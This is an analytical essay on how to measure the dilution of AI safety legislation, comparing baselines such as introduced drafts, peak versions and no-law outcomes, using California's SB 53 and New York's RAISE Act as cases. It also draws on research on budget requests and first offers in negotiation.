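# Choosing the baseline for measuring dilution of AI safety legislation

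## What does it mean to say that an AI law was watered down?

Watering down a law means removing or softening its requirements before it is enacted. Journalists, campaigners and legislators often use the phrase about the laws that American states have passed since 2025 on the safety of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws, while Congress has passed no general law of this kind. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank AEI, describes all three state laws as oversight through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Developers publish how they deal with severe risks and tell the state when something goes badly wrong. California and New York both define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computational operations.

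Dilution is the loss of legal strength between a baseline and the final law. The baseline is the text or situation with which someone compares that law, and people who complain of dilution often don't state it. In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York agreed to sign the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, after its sponsors accepted a rewrite of much of it. City & State New York reported the news under the headline *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). In the article, state senator Andrew Gounardes, one of the two sponsors, called the result "the strongest law in the country". Both descriptions can be true because the headline's baseline is the bill that the legislature had passed in June, while Gounardes's is what other states had.

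### From filing to signature

State procedures differ in detail but share an outline, which California's illustrates well. A legislator takes an idea to the Legislative Counsel, the legislature's law office, which drafts it as a bill. The legislator, now the bill's author, files it, and the text filed that day is the introduced draft. After 30 days, the bill can be heard in the policy committee for its subject. A bill that costs the state money must also pass an appropriations committee. Committee members hear supporters and opponents and can change the text before they vote, and a bill may be amended several times, according to the California Legislative Counsel's *A Guide for Accessing California Legislative Information on the Internet*. Some amendments come from the author. Others are hostile, which the California State Senate's *Glossary Of Terms* defines as proposed by another member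 and opposed by the author.

A bill that passes committee goes to a vote of the whole house, where most bills need 21 of 40 senators or 41 of 80 Assembly members. Only a fraction of bills get that far, according to the California State Capitol Museum's *Life Cycle of a Bill*. The second house then repeats the process. If it changes the text, the first house must agree to the changes, a step called concurrence. If the first house doesn't agree, a conference committee of three members from each house tries to produce a joint version. The agreed text, called the enrolled bill, goes to the governor, who can sign it, let it become law unsigned, or veto it. Two-thirds of each house can override a veto. The Secretary of State gives a bill that becomes law a chapter number, and its text is then called the chaptered version. At nearly every step, someone can stop the bill and so can ask for changes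 in exchange for letting it through.

New York's process is similar, but it labels versions with letters. The first amendment to a bill produces the "A" version and the second produces the "B" version, according to the New York City Bar Association's *New York State Legislative Process*, and both houses must pass an identical text. The RAISE Act reached the governor as S6953B in the Senate and A6453B in the Assembly, so it was the bill's third version.

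New York governors can also change bills through chapter amendments. As MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains, the governor negotiates changes with the sponsor and the legislative leaders, then signs the bill as the legislature passed it, and the leaders introduce a separate bill that makes the changes. Developers will therefore have to obey the amended text rather than the version the governor first signed.

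### Several originals

A single bill can have half a dozen official texts. California law requires the state to publish the introduced, amended, enrolled and chaptered forms of every bill, so anyone can compare them, but they still have to decide which one counts as "the original".

As filed, the RAISE Act required large developers to hire outside auditors and protected employees who reported risks. Legislators removed both provisions before they passed the bill in June 2025. The passed bill still barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The chapter amendments then removed that ban. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that Hochul had crossed out "the original RAISE Act", meaning the text that both houses had passed. MultiState uses "original" for the filed text in one paragraph and for the passed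 text in another. A reader who starts from the filed text will count both the audits and the release ban as losses, while one who starts from the June text will miss the audits.

Some bills are filed as placeholders with almost no content, which legislators mean to add later by amendment. In *Designating “Spot” Bills in the California Legislature*, Micheli (2026) distinguishes spot bills, which make no substantive change to existing law, from intent bills, which only state what the legislature intends to do. Micheli's sample spot bill changes "this State" to "this state" in a section of the Civil Code and tidies the sentence around it. California's SB 53, which became the state's frontier AI law in September 2025, began as a one-sentence intent bill. Writers who call it diluted must therefore be comparing it with some other text. In Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might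 stand a chance*, the baseline is SB 1047, a separate bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

### Four baselines

People who say a law was watered down are usually comparing it with one of four baselines. The first is the introduced draft, which is the easiest to find because the state publishes it. But the draft may be a placeholder, or it may contain padding (demands the sponsor added expecting to bargain them away). The second is the advocates' ideal, the text that a named group would enact if it faced no opposition. This comparison shows how far the law falls short of what that group wants, but another group may want something else.

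The attainable text is the strongest version of the bill that everyone able to block it would have let through at the time. No official record contains it, so it has to be estimated.

The no-law outcome, which political scientists call the reversion point, is what would have happened had the bill failed. It usually still includes some safeguards, because companies follow some safety practices voluntarily, other laws still apply, and a governor can act without the legislature. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that Newsom told agencies to draft rules reviving parts of the bill he vetoed two years earlier, including its "kill switch", a means of shutting a model down.

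### The share lost and the amount gained

A strength score is a number standing for how much a text demands of AI developers. Its only use here is to make the comparisons explicit. Let B be the score of the baseline, F the score of the final law and N the score of the no-law outcome. The share of the baseline's strength that the law has lost is then

(B − F) / (B − N)

The numerator is the drop from the baseline to the final law, and the denominator is the drop from the baseline to no law. A result of 0% means the law is as strong as the baseline, and 100% means it achieves no more than if the bill had failed. The retained share is 100% minus this result, or (F − N) / (B − N).

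Suppose a sponsor files a bill that scores 80 on a scale where having no law scores 0. The bill's keenest supporters would have liked a text that scored 100, and the strongest text that could have passed would have scored 40. The final law scores 30.

| Baseline | B | Points lost (B − F) | Share lost | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced draft | 80 | 50 | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| Advocates' ideal | 100 | 70 | 70% | 30% |
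| Attainable text | 40 | 10 | 25% | 75% |

The law is the same in every row, so a campaigner and the sponsor can both be right when the campaigner complains that 70% of what the public needed is missing and the sponsor claims to have secured three-quarters of what was possible. The gain over no law, F − N, is 30 points in each row.

The no-law outcome cannot be added to the table as a fourth row, because putting N in place of B turns the formula into (0 − 30) / (0 − 0), and division by zero is undefined. The share measures how much of the distance between no law and the baseline the final law failed to cover, and that distance is zero when the baseline is no law. The formula also fails for a placeholder bill, which contains no requirements and so scores the same as no law.

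Gains are measured from the no-law outcome, which also affects the other three comparisons. Suppose that developers would have taken precautions worth 10 points without any law. The gain then shrinks from 30 to 20 points. The share lost rises to about 71% against the introduced draft, 78% against the ideal and 33% against the attainable text, even though the wording of all three is unchanged.

The same clause can count as a loss or a gain, depending on the baseline. The final RAISE Act allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. MultiState counts that as a steep cut from the $30 million allowed by the bill the legislature passed. The sponsors' press release, New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), counts it as an increase over California's law, which allows at most $1 million per violation. The sponsors' baseline is close to having no RAISE Act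 at all, because the largest developers would still have been subject to California's law if the act had failed.

The two measures are also relevant to different decisions. While SB 1047 awaited Governor Newsom's decision in 2024, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus listed what amendments had taken out of it. The bill no longer created a new state agency to monitor compliance or made AI companies certify their safety testing under penalty of perjury. Developers had to take "reasonable care" that their models would do no harm, instead of providing "reasonable assurance". In *Why California’s AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, Marcus regretted all these changes but still wanted Newsom to sign. These positions were consistent because the stronger text was no longer available, and Newsom had to choose between the amended bill and no bill.

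### Where the scores come from

A bill's strength score is an analyst's judgment, since legislatures don't score their own bills. The analyst has to decide, for example, how much a duty to hire auditors counts compared with a tenfold larger fine. The choice of units doesn't affect the result. If the analyst doubles every score, or adds 50 to each, a loss of 62.5% is still 62.5%. But the spacing between scores does affect it, so a ranking from strongest to weakest isn't enough to calculate a share.

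Researchers have begun to score AI laws systematically. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) gives each law or bill several scores. In one of its tables, the Secure AI Act scores higher than the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in five of the seven columns and lower in the other two, by 15 points in one of them. Anyone who wants a single ranking has to decide which columns count.

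Political scientists have tried to avoid such judgments by counting changes to the text. Martin and Vanberg, who study coalition governments, counted how many articles differed between a government's draft and the final law. That count doesn't show how much each article changed. *Tracking Amendments to Legislation and Other Political Texts* (2016) presents an algorithm that finds the smallest number of edits needed to turn one version into another. Both methods are easier to replicate than a strength score, but they measure how much the text changed, not whether the law became weaker. The length of an amendment doesn't show whether it changes a duty or only tidies the prose. In the RAISE Act negotiations, for example, legislators got one verb changed, so that developers must explain how they will "handle" various risks, where the governor's proposal had said "approach". City & State New York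 listed that among the changes that strengthened the law.

The same set of amendments can weaken a bill in some ways and strengthen it in others. The last amendments to SB 53 cut back several duties, but they also lowered the number of casualties that makes an event catastrophic from 100 to 50, as San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* reported, which widened the law's reach. A single score has to weigh these changes against each other, and two careful readers could weigh them differently.

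### Weaker and worse

A strength score measures how much a text requires, not whether the requirements do any good. Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor in the Assembly, defended the removal of its whistleblower section by saying that New York's labor law already covered most, if not all, of the same conduct. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by another Washington think tank, calls the removal a missed opportunity, since nearly all the other frameworks it examined have whistleblower protections. If Bores is right, the section added little to the protection that would exist without the act, and a scorer who gave it full marks in the introduced draft would overstate the loss.

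The kill switch in SB 1047 raises a harder problem, because no existing law served the same purpose. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut a covered model down completely. Critics called this technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A bill without the requirement is plainly weaker, but it is worse only if developers could have met the requirement at a tolerable cost. That depends on engineering and economics, and cannot be determined by comparing drafts.

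## What does comparison with the first introduced draft show?

The introduced draft is easy to find, carries a date, and gives supporters and opponents of the bill the same text to consult. It also exists before the public bargaining starts, so nobody can pick it afterwards to make the result look better or worse. It is convenient for large studies because a researcher can download the first and last versions of a thousand bills without interviewing anyone.

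California's SB 53 is a hard test for this baseline. LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *CA SB53* (2025), lists the filing in January 2025 and seven rounds of amendment before the governor signed the bill in September. The law is far stronger than the first of these eight texts but weaker than the sixth.

### From one sentence to a law

State senator Scott Wiener filed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on January 7. As filed, its operative text is a single sentence declaring that the Legislature intends to establish safeguards for frontier models and to build the state's capacity to use AI. It adds that the future legislation may include the findings of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Governor Newsom had convened the group after vetoing SB 1047, and it did not publish its final report until June. The placeholder gave Wiener a bill in the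 legislative calendar before the experts had finished. The official digest says the bill needs no fiscal committee review, presumably because a statement of intent costs nothing to carry out. By September, the state's Department of Justice expected its share of the work under the bill to cost about $2 million a year.

The amendment of February 27 added the bill's first duties. AGORA's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025), a copy of the amended text in an online archive of AI laws, has two parts. The first set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers. The second barred developers from punishing employees who reported a "critical risk", meaning a risk of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. This second part covered any developer that had trained a model with at least $100 million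 worth of computing power, and it protected ordinary staff as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. Neither part required a company to publish a safety plan or report an accident. The archive prints the January filing date above this February text, so a reader could easily mistake it for the introduced draft.

The Senate passed the bill 37–0 on May 28, after two more amendments, but it still had no transparency duties. Senator Scott Wiener added those on July 8 and announced them in a press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure Based on Recommendations*. Companies that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a safety and security protocol, publish a transparency report with each new model, and tell the Attorney General about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The amended text provided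 for a fine but left the amount blank.

A week later, an Assembly committee went further. Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the staff analysis for the July 16 hearing, shows the amendments with the deleted text struck out. From 2030, an independent auditor would check every year whether each large developer had followed its own protocol. The committee chose that date to give the AI auditing industry time to grow. Developers would also have to disclose the capability thresholds at which they consider a model dangerous, report the first time a model crossed one, and say whether they could shut their models down. They would have to warn the authorities within 24 hours if an incident put lives in imminent danger. The committee also filled in the fine amounts, which had been left blank, with a maximum of $10 million.

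The committee's markup shows that the July amendments also strengthened the bill by cutting the casualty threshold from 100 to 50, although San Francisco Public Press dated that change to September 5. The committee made one concession in July, exempting developers with annual revenues of $100 million or less. Bloomberg Law reported the day's changes under the headline *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). The amended text, dated July 17, was the strongest version of the bill.

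The bill then went to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which privately decides whether costly bills may go forward. Two days before that decision, Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025) reported that Wiener was negotiating with the bill's opponents in the tech industry. The committee released the bill with amendments on August 29. California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the resulting text of September 2, gives a revenue threshold of $500 million. It repeats the July committee's list of additions except for the audits, which suggests that the audits were removed at this stage. The bill still gave contractors whistleblower protection.

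On September 5, the Assembly rewrote much of the bill on the floor. The committee chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, explained in the hearing recorded in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025) that the changes were large enough that the privacy committee had to hear the bill again. The Assembly passed the new text 59–7 on September 12, the Senate agreed to it 29–8 the next day, and Newsom signed it on September 29.

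### What the last amendments took out

*SB 53* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025), the committee's second analysis, lists 13 ways in which legislators had narrowed the bill since July "to address opposition concerns". The first is the removal of the audits. The July version would also have required developers to publish their assessments of the risks from models they use only internally, but now they send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The Attorney General also lost the power to update the definition of a covered developer, and the Department of Technology can only recommend that the Legislature change it.

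The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), confirms that the incident reporting requirements became narrower. The July version required developers to report any theft of a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. Under the law, they must report a theft only if it results in death or bodily injury. Loss of control over a model also counts only if it kills or injures someone, whereas the July version included damage to property. The law drops the July requirement to report that a model has crossed a danger threshold. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told San Francisco Public Press that anyone with full control of stolen weights can train a model's safeguards away. If so, the state could learn of a theft only after it has caused harm that an early report might have prevented.

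The whistleblower provisions shrank too, though less than some coverage suggested. They now protect only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and no longer cover contractors, advisers or board members. The statute protects a covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk. The employee doesn't have to wait for harm to occur or turn out to be right, contrary to a later San Francisco Public Press article, which reported that even these employees have no protection until harm has occurred, unless they correctly predict a catastrophe. The statute also protects covered employees who report that the developer has broken the act's other rules. Employees in other jobs can still report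 such violations under California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 expressly leaves in place.

The fines are the most misleading item. The committee's list records a cut in the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, and the press repeated that claim. But the July text reserved the $10 million maximum for one kind of offense, and its other maximum fines were much lower. In the table below, "danger" means a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe.

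| Violation | Maximum fine, July text | Maximum fine, enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowing, no danger | $10,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing without danger, or unknowing with danger | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing, with danger, first time | $1 million | $1 million |
| Knowing, with danger, repeated | $10 million | $1 million |

The limit fell in one row and rose in two, so legislators did not simply divide the fines by ten. The July text would also have given a developer 30 days to correct a first minor violation without paying a fine, and the law has no such grace period. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups complained that the September text allowed a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error". But the law ties each fine to the severity of the violation, so a court is unlikely to impose a fine near $1 million for a late document. The worst offenders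 still face a much lower maximum fine than they would have under the July text.

Some of the late changes made the bill stronger. In July, it applied only to developers above the revenue threshold. The law also requires smaller companies that train frontier models to report incidents, publish basic information about each model and follow the whistleblower rules, although its civil fines apply only to large developers. Large developers must review their safety frameworks every year and "comply with" them. The July text required developers to "implement" their protocols but did not contain the words "comply with".

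Official documents can be out of date as well. The analysis of the September 2 text describes the fine as unspecified, although the bill had specified an amount since July. Its opening summary also mentions a duty on operators of computing clusters to collect information about their customers, which was in SB 1047 but is in neither the July amendments nor the enacted law. The record also doesn't show who asked for each change. When San Francisco Public Press asked Wiener's office, a spokesperson said they were unable to answer.

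### Which text was the original?

SB 53 was introduced as a placeholder with nothing to remove, so strictly speaking it was not watered down from that draft, and the share lost is undefined. The natural alternative is to use the first text with real content, but that text differs by provision. It dates from February 27 for whistleblower protection, July 8 for transparency reports, and July 17 for audits.

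Journalists have tended to use a late version as the baseline without saying so. San Francisco Public Press wrote that fines had come down from $10 million "in the original draft", but that figure first appeared in the sixth of the eight texts. The same article says that the bill was strongest in July, so its actual baseline is the July version. The outlet's later article says that "early drafts" protected board members, who appear in the July text but not the February one. Readers of either article could reasonably conclude that Wiener had introduced a tough bill and then weakened it, but the tough provisions first appeared six months after the filing.

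A third possible baseline is the text that a legislative chamber passed, which has a better claim to importance than most drafts because a majority of elected members voted for it. For SB 53, though, the Senate and the Assembly passed very different texts. The Senate's May version had whistleblower protection and CalCompute but no transparency duties, while the Assembly's September version is identical to the law. Both privacy committee analyses print the Senate's 37–0 vote at the top, above descriptions of duties that the Senate had not yet seen. When senators voted on those duties, eight opposed the bill.

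The scores in the next table are invented to show how much the choice of baseline matters. Having no law scores 0, and the final law scores 30.

| Baseline | Score | Share lost | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced draft (January) | 0 | undefined | undefined |
| Passed by the Senate (May) | 15 | −100% | 200% |
| Peak (July) | 50 | 40% | 60% |
| Passed by the Assembly (September) | 30 | 0% | 100% |

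The negative loss means that the law in this example is twice as strong as the bill the Senate passed in May. But the law protects fewer whistleblowers than the early versions did, and the figure does not reflect that loss.

Comparison with the peak shows what the bill's opponents, and anyone else with influence over the last amendments, removed. An organization that endorsed the July text also has good reason to judge the law against it. But as a general measure of dilution, the peak is biased towards finding a loss. By definition, no later text is stronger than the peak, so the comparison can never show a gain. Suppose one bill scores 30 from filing to signature, while another climbs from 0 to 50 and then falls back to 30. The two laws are equally strong, but the second appears to have lost 40%, so a sponsor who tries to add something and fails ends up with a worse record than one who never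 tried.

Errors in scoring make this worse. If all eight versions of a bill are equally strong, and an analyst scores each with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 5 points, the highest score will on average be about 7 points too high, because choosing the highest score favors versions that were scored too high. The law will then seem to have lost about 7 points from its peak, although it has lost nothing. This false loss grows the more often legislators amend the bill.

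Calling the July text "original" also overstates its support. It was the current version for 47 days, and neither house voted on it. It was not the strongest version in every respect, because it left out the smaller developers that the law now covers. An analyst could combine the strongest wording of each clause from all eight versions, but nobody ever filed a bill with that combination of clauses.

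### A full draft can have the same problem

The first draft of the European Union's AI Act is a poor baseline for frontier models. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 ran to 85 articles, but it regulated AI systems mainly according to their uses, such as screening job applicants, and gave the developers of general-purpose models no duties of their own. Lawmakers turned their attention to those models after ChatGPT appeared the following year.

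In June 2023, the European Parliament adopted a negotiating position that would have required developers of all foundation models (broadly trained models that others can adapt to many tasks) to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. The final Act of 2024 is narrower. It requires most developers of general-purpose models to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Only developers of models with "systemic risk" must assess and reduce that risk. By default, these are models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that this threshold is one-tenth of California's. These developers must also report serious incidents, which Parliament's article on foundation models did not require.

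On general-purpose models, the Act is clearly stronger than the Commission's draft but, on balance, weaker than Parliament's position. The Commission's draft did not cover these models because it was written before the problem arose, not because anyone had negotiated away their developers' duties. The first draft of any AI bill that takes years to pass can likewise omit problems that emerge later.

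### Why counting changed words doesn't help

Edit counts can't show whether a law became weaker, because turning one text into another takes the same number of edits in either direction. Turning SB 53's July text into the enacted law, which removes the audits, takes as many insertions, deletions and substitutions in total as turning the law back into the July text, which restores them.

An analyst might try to recover the direction by checking whether the text grew or shrank. SB 53 shows why this fails:

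- Legislators weakened the bill by deleting its audit section, which was about 200 words long.
- They also weakened it by adding words. The phrase "that results in death or bodily injury" excused developers from reporting most thefts of model weights.
- Replacing 100 with 50 in the definition of catastrophic risk widened the bill's reach without changing its length.
- Replacing $100 million with $500 million in the revenue threshold narrowed the reach of nearly every duty in the bill, again by changing one number.

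Renaming terms can inflate a count of edits between versions. On September 5, "safety and security protocol" became "frontier AI framework" and "large developer" became "large frontier developer" wherever they appeared. A program would count dozens of edits, although the new names by themselves changed nobody's duties. When the introduced draft is a placeholder, almost every word of the final law counts as an insertion, so the total mostly measures the law's length. An analyst can use the count to choose which versions to read closely, but someone still has to read them and decide what each change does.

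## How much do sponsors ask for beyond what they expect to get?

Comparing two drafts shows what legislators removed, but not whether the sponsor expected to keep it. A sponsor who pads a bill might ask for yearly safety audits but be content with one every three years, or might add a licensing scheme to trade for a committee chair's support. Anyone who compares the draft with the final law will count the scheme as a loss, although the sponsor never expected to win it.

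Padding depends on what the sponsor expects, so readers can't identify it from a bill's wording. Two legislators can file the same strict text, one believing that all of it will pass and the other planning to give half of it away. If both bills lose half their strength, only the first legislator has suffered a real defeat, because the second planned for roughly that result.

### What padding does to the figures

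Suppose two sponsors face the same legislature, on a scale where having no law scores 0. One files a sincere bill, which contains only what the sponsor seriously hopes to enact, and it scores 40. The other adds padding and files a bill that scores 80. Both bills become laws that score 30. The sincere bill has lost (40 − 30) / 40, or 25%, of its strength, and the padded bill has lost (80 − 30) / 80, or 62.5%. The laws are equally strong, so the difference between the two figures comes entirely from the padding.

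Padding may also strengthen the final text, as the sponsor intends. If it lifts the text from 30 to 34, the padded bill has lost (80 − 34) / 80, or 57.5%. That is still more than twice the sincere bill's loss, even though the padded bill produced the stronger law. Ranking the two sponsors by the share they lost would therefore put them in the wrong order.

An analyst could try to correct for this by subtracting the padding from the draft before calculating the loss. The next table shows this calculation for the bill that starts at 80 and ends at 30.

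| Padding the analyst assumes | Draft without padding | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 62.5% |
| 20 | 60 | 50% |
| 40 | 40 | 25% |
| 50 | 30 | 0% |
| 60 | 20 | −50% |

The results range from a large loss to a gain, and the rows differ only in the guess about what the sponsor had in mind.

Large demands can also cause a bill to fail. Suppose the sincere bill passes with probability 0.6, so it yields 0.6 × 30 = 18 points on average. A padded bill yields 34 points if it passes, so its average is higher only if its probability of passing is above 18/34, or about 0.53. In this example, padding therefore helps only if it lowers the chance of passage by less than about 7 percentage points. A sponsor who badly needs some law this year would accept less risk than that.

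The threshold also depends on what happens if no law passes. If existing safeguards are worth 10 points, the sincere bill gains 20 points when it passes and the padded one gains 24, so the threshold falls to 0.6 × 20/24, or 0.5. The sponsor loses less from failure when some protection already exists, and so can risk asking for more.

Failed bills have no final text, so any study that compares drafts with enacted laws leaves them out. It would include the padded bills that passed but miss the ones that failed because of padding, so it would make padding look safer than it is. It would also make padded laws look badly diluted.

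### Evidence from state budgets

State budgeting follows a similar process, in which an agency requests money, the governor recommends an amount, and the legislature appropriates one. All three figures are in dollars, so no strength score is needed. Researchers have measured an agency's success either by the share of its request that it received or by its budget's growth over the previous one. The share of the request is close to the retained share of an introduced draft, while growth is closer to the gain over no law.

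*Agency Requests, Gubernatorial Support and Budget Success in State Legislatures* (Sharkansky, 1968) examined agencies that had asked for at least $500,000 and calculated correlations separately for each state. Its measure of padding, or something close to it, was acquisitiveness, the size of the increase an agency requested. More acquisitive agencies tended to get a smaller share of their requests, but their budgets tended to grow more.

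An invented example shows how both can be true. Two agencies each have a budget of $100 million. One asks for $110 million and gets $105 million, which is 95% of its request and 5% growth. The other asks for $130 million and gets $112 million, which is 86% of its request but 12% growth. By the draft-to-final method, the second agency did worse, even though its budget grew more.

Sharkansky's correlations don't prove that asking for more causes an agency to get more. The lower share is partly arithmetic. Suppose two agencies each had a budget of $100 million, and the legislature ignored their requests and gave both 5% more. The one that asked for $130 million would get 81% of its request, and the one that asked for $110 million would get 95%. The faster growth could also reflect real needs, since an agency that has to open a new prison will probably both ask for more and receive more, without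 any padding.

Agencies that sought large increases lost the largest share of what they requested in states with high spending and few elected officials. They gained the most budget growth in states with low spending and debt. Sharkansky could use only states that published both agencies' requests and the governor's recommendations, and warned that this sample might overrepresent states with older budget procedures.

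Thompson (1987) repeated part of the study nearly two decades later in *Agency Requests, Gubernatorial Support, and Budget Success in State Legislatures Revisited*, and found that behavior around states' general funds had stayed fairly stable, but agencies had become more acquisitive and governors and legislatures slightly more generous. If requests grow faster than appropriations, the share granted falls even when every budget rises. Similarly, a series of bills could look more and more diluted even though each sponsor got slightly more than the last, because the sponsors' requests grew faster than what they got.

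A large gap between the request and the result can also reflect a lack of political allies. *Partisanship and Purse Strings* (Moncrief and Thompson, 1980) reran part of Sharkansky's analysis and found strong support for the idea that the budget process depends largely on whether the governor's party controls the legislature. Clarke's *Budget Requests and Agency Head Selection Methods*, which used data from more than 500 agencies in 13 states, found that elected agency heads from the governor's party received more support from the governor than other agency heads did, both for their requests and for growth. Elected heads from the opposing party had no such advantage. An analyst who treated every unmet request as padding would conclude that agency heads pad less when they belong to the governor's party.

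Even budget officials may not agree on what success means. Duncombe and Kinney (1987), in *Agency Budget Success*, studied how officials in five western states define it. The definitions they considered included growth over the previous budget, the percentage of the request granted, good relations with the legislature, and flexibility in spending. An official who cares most about good relations has a reason not to pad the request, even if padding would bring in more money this year.

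For AI legislation, the most useful result is that the same large request can look like a failure on one measure and a success on the other. The budget studies are little help in judging the risk of failure, because a legislature that rejects an agency's increase will normally still fund the agency, whereas one that rejects an AI bill may leave the state with no law on the subject. Agencies also submit requests for every budget, so reviewers can learn which ones exaggerate, but legislators have much less evidence about a colleague who has written only one or two AI bills.

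### What large first offers do

The main reason to expect padding to strengthen a law is anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just heard. Anchoring affects experts as well as novices. *When to Make the First Offer in Negotiations* (Galinsky, 2004) describes an experiment in which customers asked German mechanics to value a damaged used car. The mechanics' estimates were 1,000 marks higher when the customer suggested 5,000 marks instead of 2,800.

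*First offers as anchors* (Galinsky and Mussweiler, 2001) tested the effect in three negotiation experiments. The side that made the first offer got the better deal, and the size of that offer strongly predicted the final price. The advantage disappeared when the other negotiator thought about their own target, the first mover's alternatives, or the worst price the first mover would accept.

Company lobbyists and governors' lawyers usually know which clauses they want removed and have a fair idea of what the sponsor would settle for. They can also make an extreme offer of their own, as Governor Hochul did with her counterproposal on the RAISE Act. Padding is more likely to influence legislators who have never thought about what an AI company's maximum fine should be.

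Later studies make the benefit look smaller. *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, 2025) combined 374 results from 90 studies with 16,334 participants. Ambitious first offers led to better deals than moderate ones by 1.14 standard deviations, a very large effect. But journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, and four of the paper's seven checks for this bias detected it. Two of those four also produced corrected estimates, of 0.56 and 0.32 standard deviations, and the 0.56 estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

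First offers also had less influence when the parties negotiated over more issues. Across all measures of deal value, the average effect was 1.17 standard deviations with one issue and 0.71 with three or more. A frontier AI bill has dozens of issues, including who must comply, what they must report and whom the law protects. A sponsor can inflate the maximum fine, but it is unclear why a high fine would anchor anyone's view of whistleblower protection.

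The same meta-analysis found that ambitious offers led to more impasses (negotiations that end without a deal), with an effect of 0.42 standard deviations. This result comes from only seven studies, all of negotiations over a single issue, but none of the seven methods for detecting publication bias found any. The evidence that large demands can prevent a deal is therefore more limited than the evidence that they improve one, though it shows fewer signs of exaggeration.

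Petrowsky and colleagues then ran two experiments. In one, 1,052 people played the buyer of a pharmaceutical plant who could spend at most $25 million. The seller opened at $21, $26, $31 or $36 million. Buyers made higher counteroffers when the opening price was higher, but they also thought that the talks were more likely to break down and that the offer was a worse basis for a future relationship. Anger at the offer helped to explain these reactions. In the other experiment, 1,069 people negotiated the sale of a café with several issues to settle. The results followed the same pattern, though the effect on counteroffers was weaker.

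*Starting high and ending with nothing* (2012) reports two earlier experiments in which extreme first offers offended recipients and caused them to walk away. The balance of power between negotiators also mattered. Columbia Business School's summary of research by Daniel Ames and Malia Mason says impasses rose sharply after aggressive single-figure offers. Negotiators did better if they opened with a modest range that began at the price they wanted, because the other side saw this as polite. A bill has to name one figure for a fine, but its sponsor can get closer to a range by announcing which parts are negotiable when filing it.

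Real transactions show both effects. *Understanding the first-offer conundrum* (2023) analyzes more than 26 million negotiations on eBay. Prices fell linearly as buyers' opening offers fell, but the risk of no sale did not rise linearly. The opening offer that best balanced the two was 80% of the seller's list price on average, and it ranged from 33% to 95% depending on the product, the demand for it and how much the buyer minded losing the sale. No single amount of exaggeration is best, even in a market with stakes of a few dollars and abundant data.

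Most of the other evidence comes from artificial settings. In the meta-analysis, 366 of the 374 results came from written scenarios, laboratories or classrooms, and 357 came from people who dealt with each other only once. Schweinsberg, Thau and Pillutla (2022) argue in *Negotiation Impasses* that such exercises push people towards agreement. They searched the texts of more than 175 teaching exercises and found 3,055 matches for words that suggest a deal, such as "agree", and 232 for words that suggest a breakdown. Breakdowns are common outside the classroom. Their survey respondents said that 29% of their latest negotiations had ended without a deal, and on eBay the figure was 55%.

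Researchers have also sometimes left out negotiations that ended in impasse. According to the Program on Negotiation's *When to Make the First Offer in Negotiations*, Max Bazerman of Harvard Business School notes that this skews the results in favor of aggressive offers. Comparing only enacted laws with their drafts introduces the same error, because it leaves out the bills that failed.

The biggest difference between negotiation exercises and legislation is that both sides in a typical exercise are worse off without a deal, while many opponents of AI safety bills would be happiest with no bill. Schweinsberg and colleagues call an impasse "forced" when only one side benefits from it, and 39% of the failed negotiations in their survey were of this kind. An extreme draft can't drive away opponents who never wanted a deal, but it can help them persuade undecided legislators or a hesitant governor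 to let the bill die.

But padding might give a governor something to take credit for. Galinsky argues that people are more satisfied with a deal when they have won concessions, so he recommends opening offers that are aggressive but not absurd. The meta-analysis, however, found that recipients of ambitious opening offers were less satisfied, by 0.40 standard deviations. Politicians may react differently from participants in an experiment because they can tell voters and donors about the concessions they won, though none of these studies tests this.

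### The dispute among AI safety advocates

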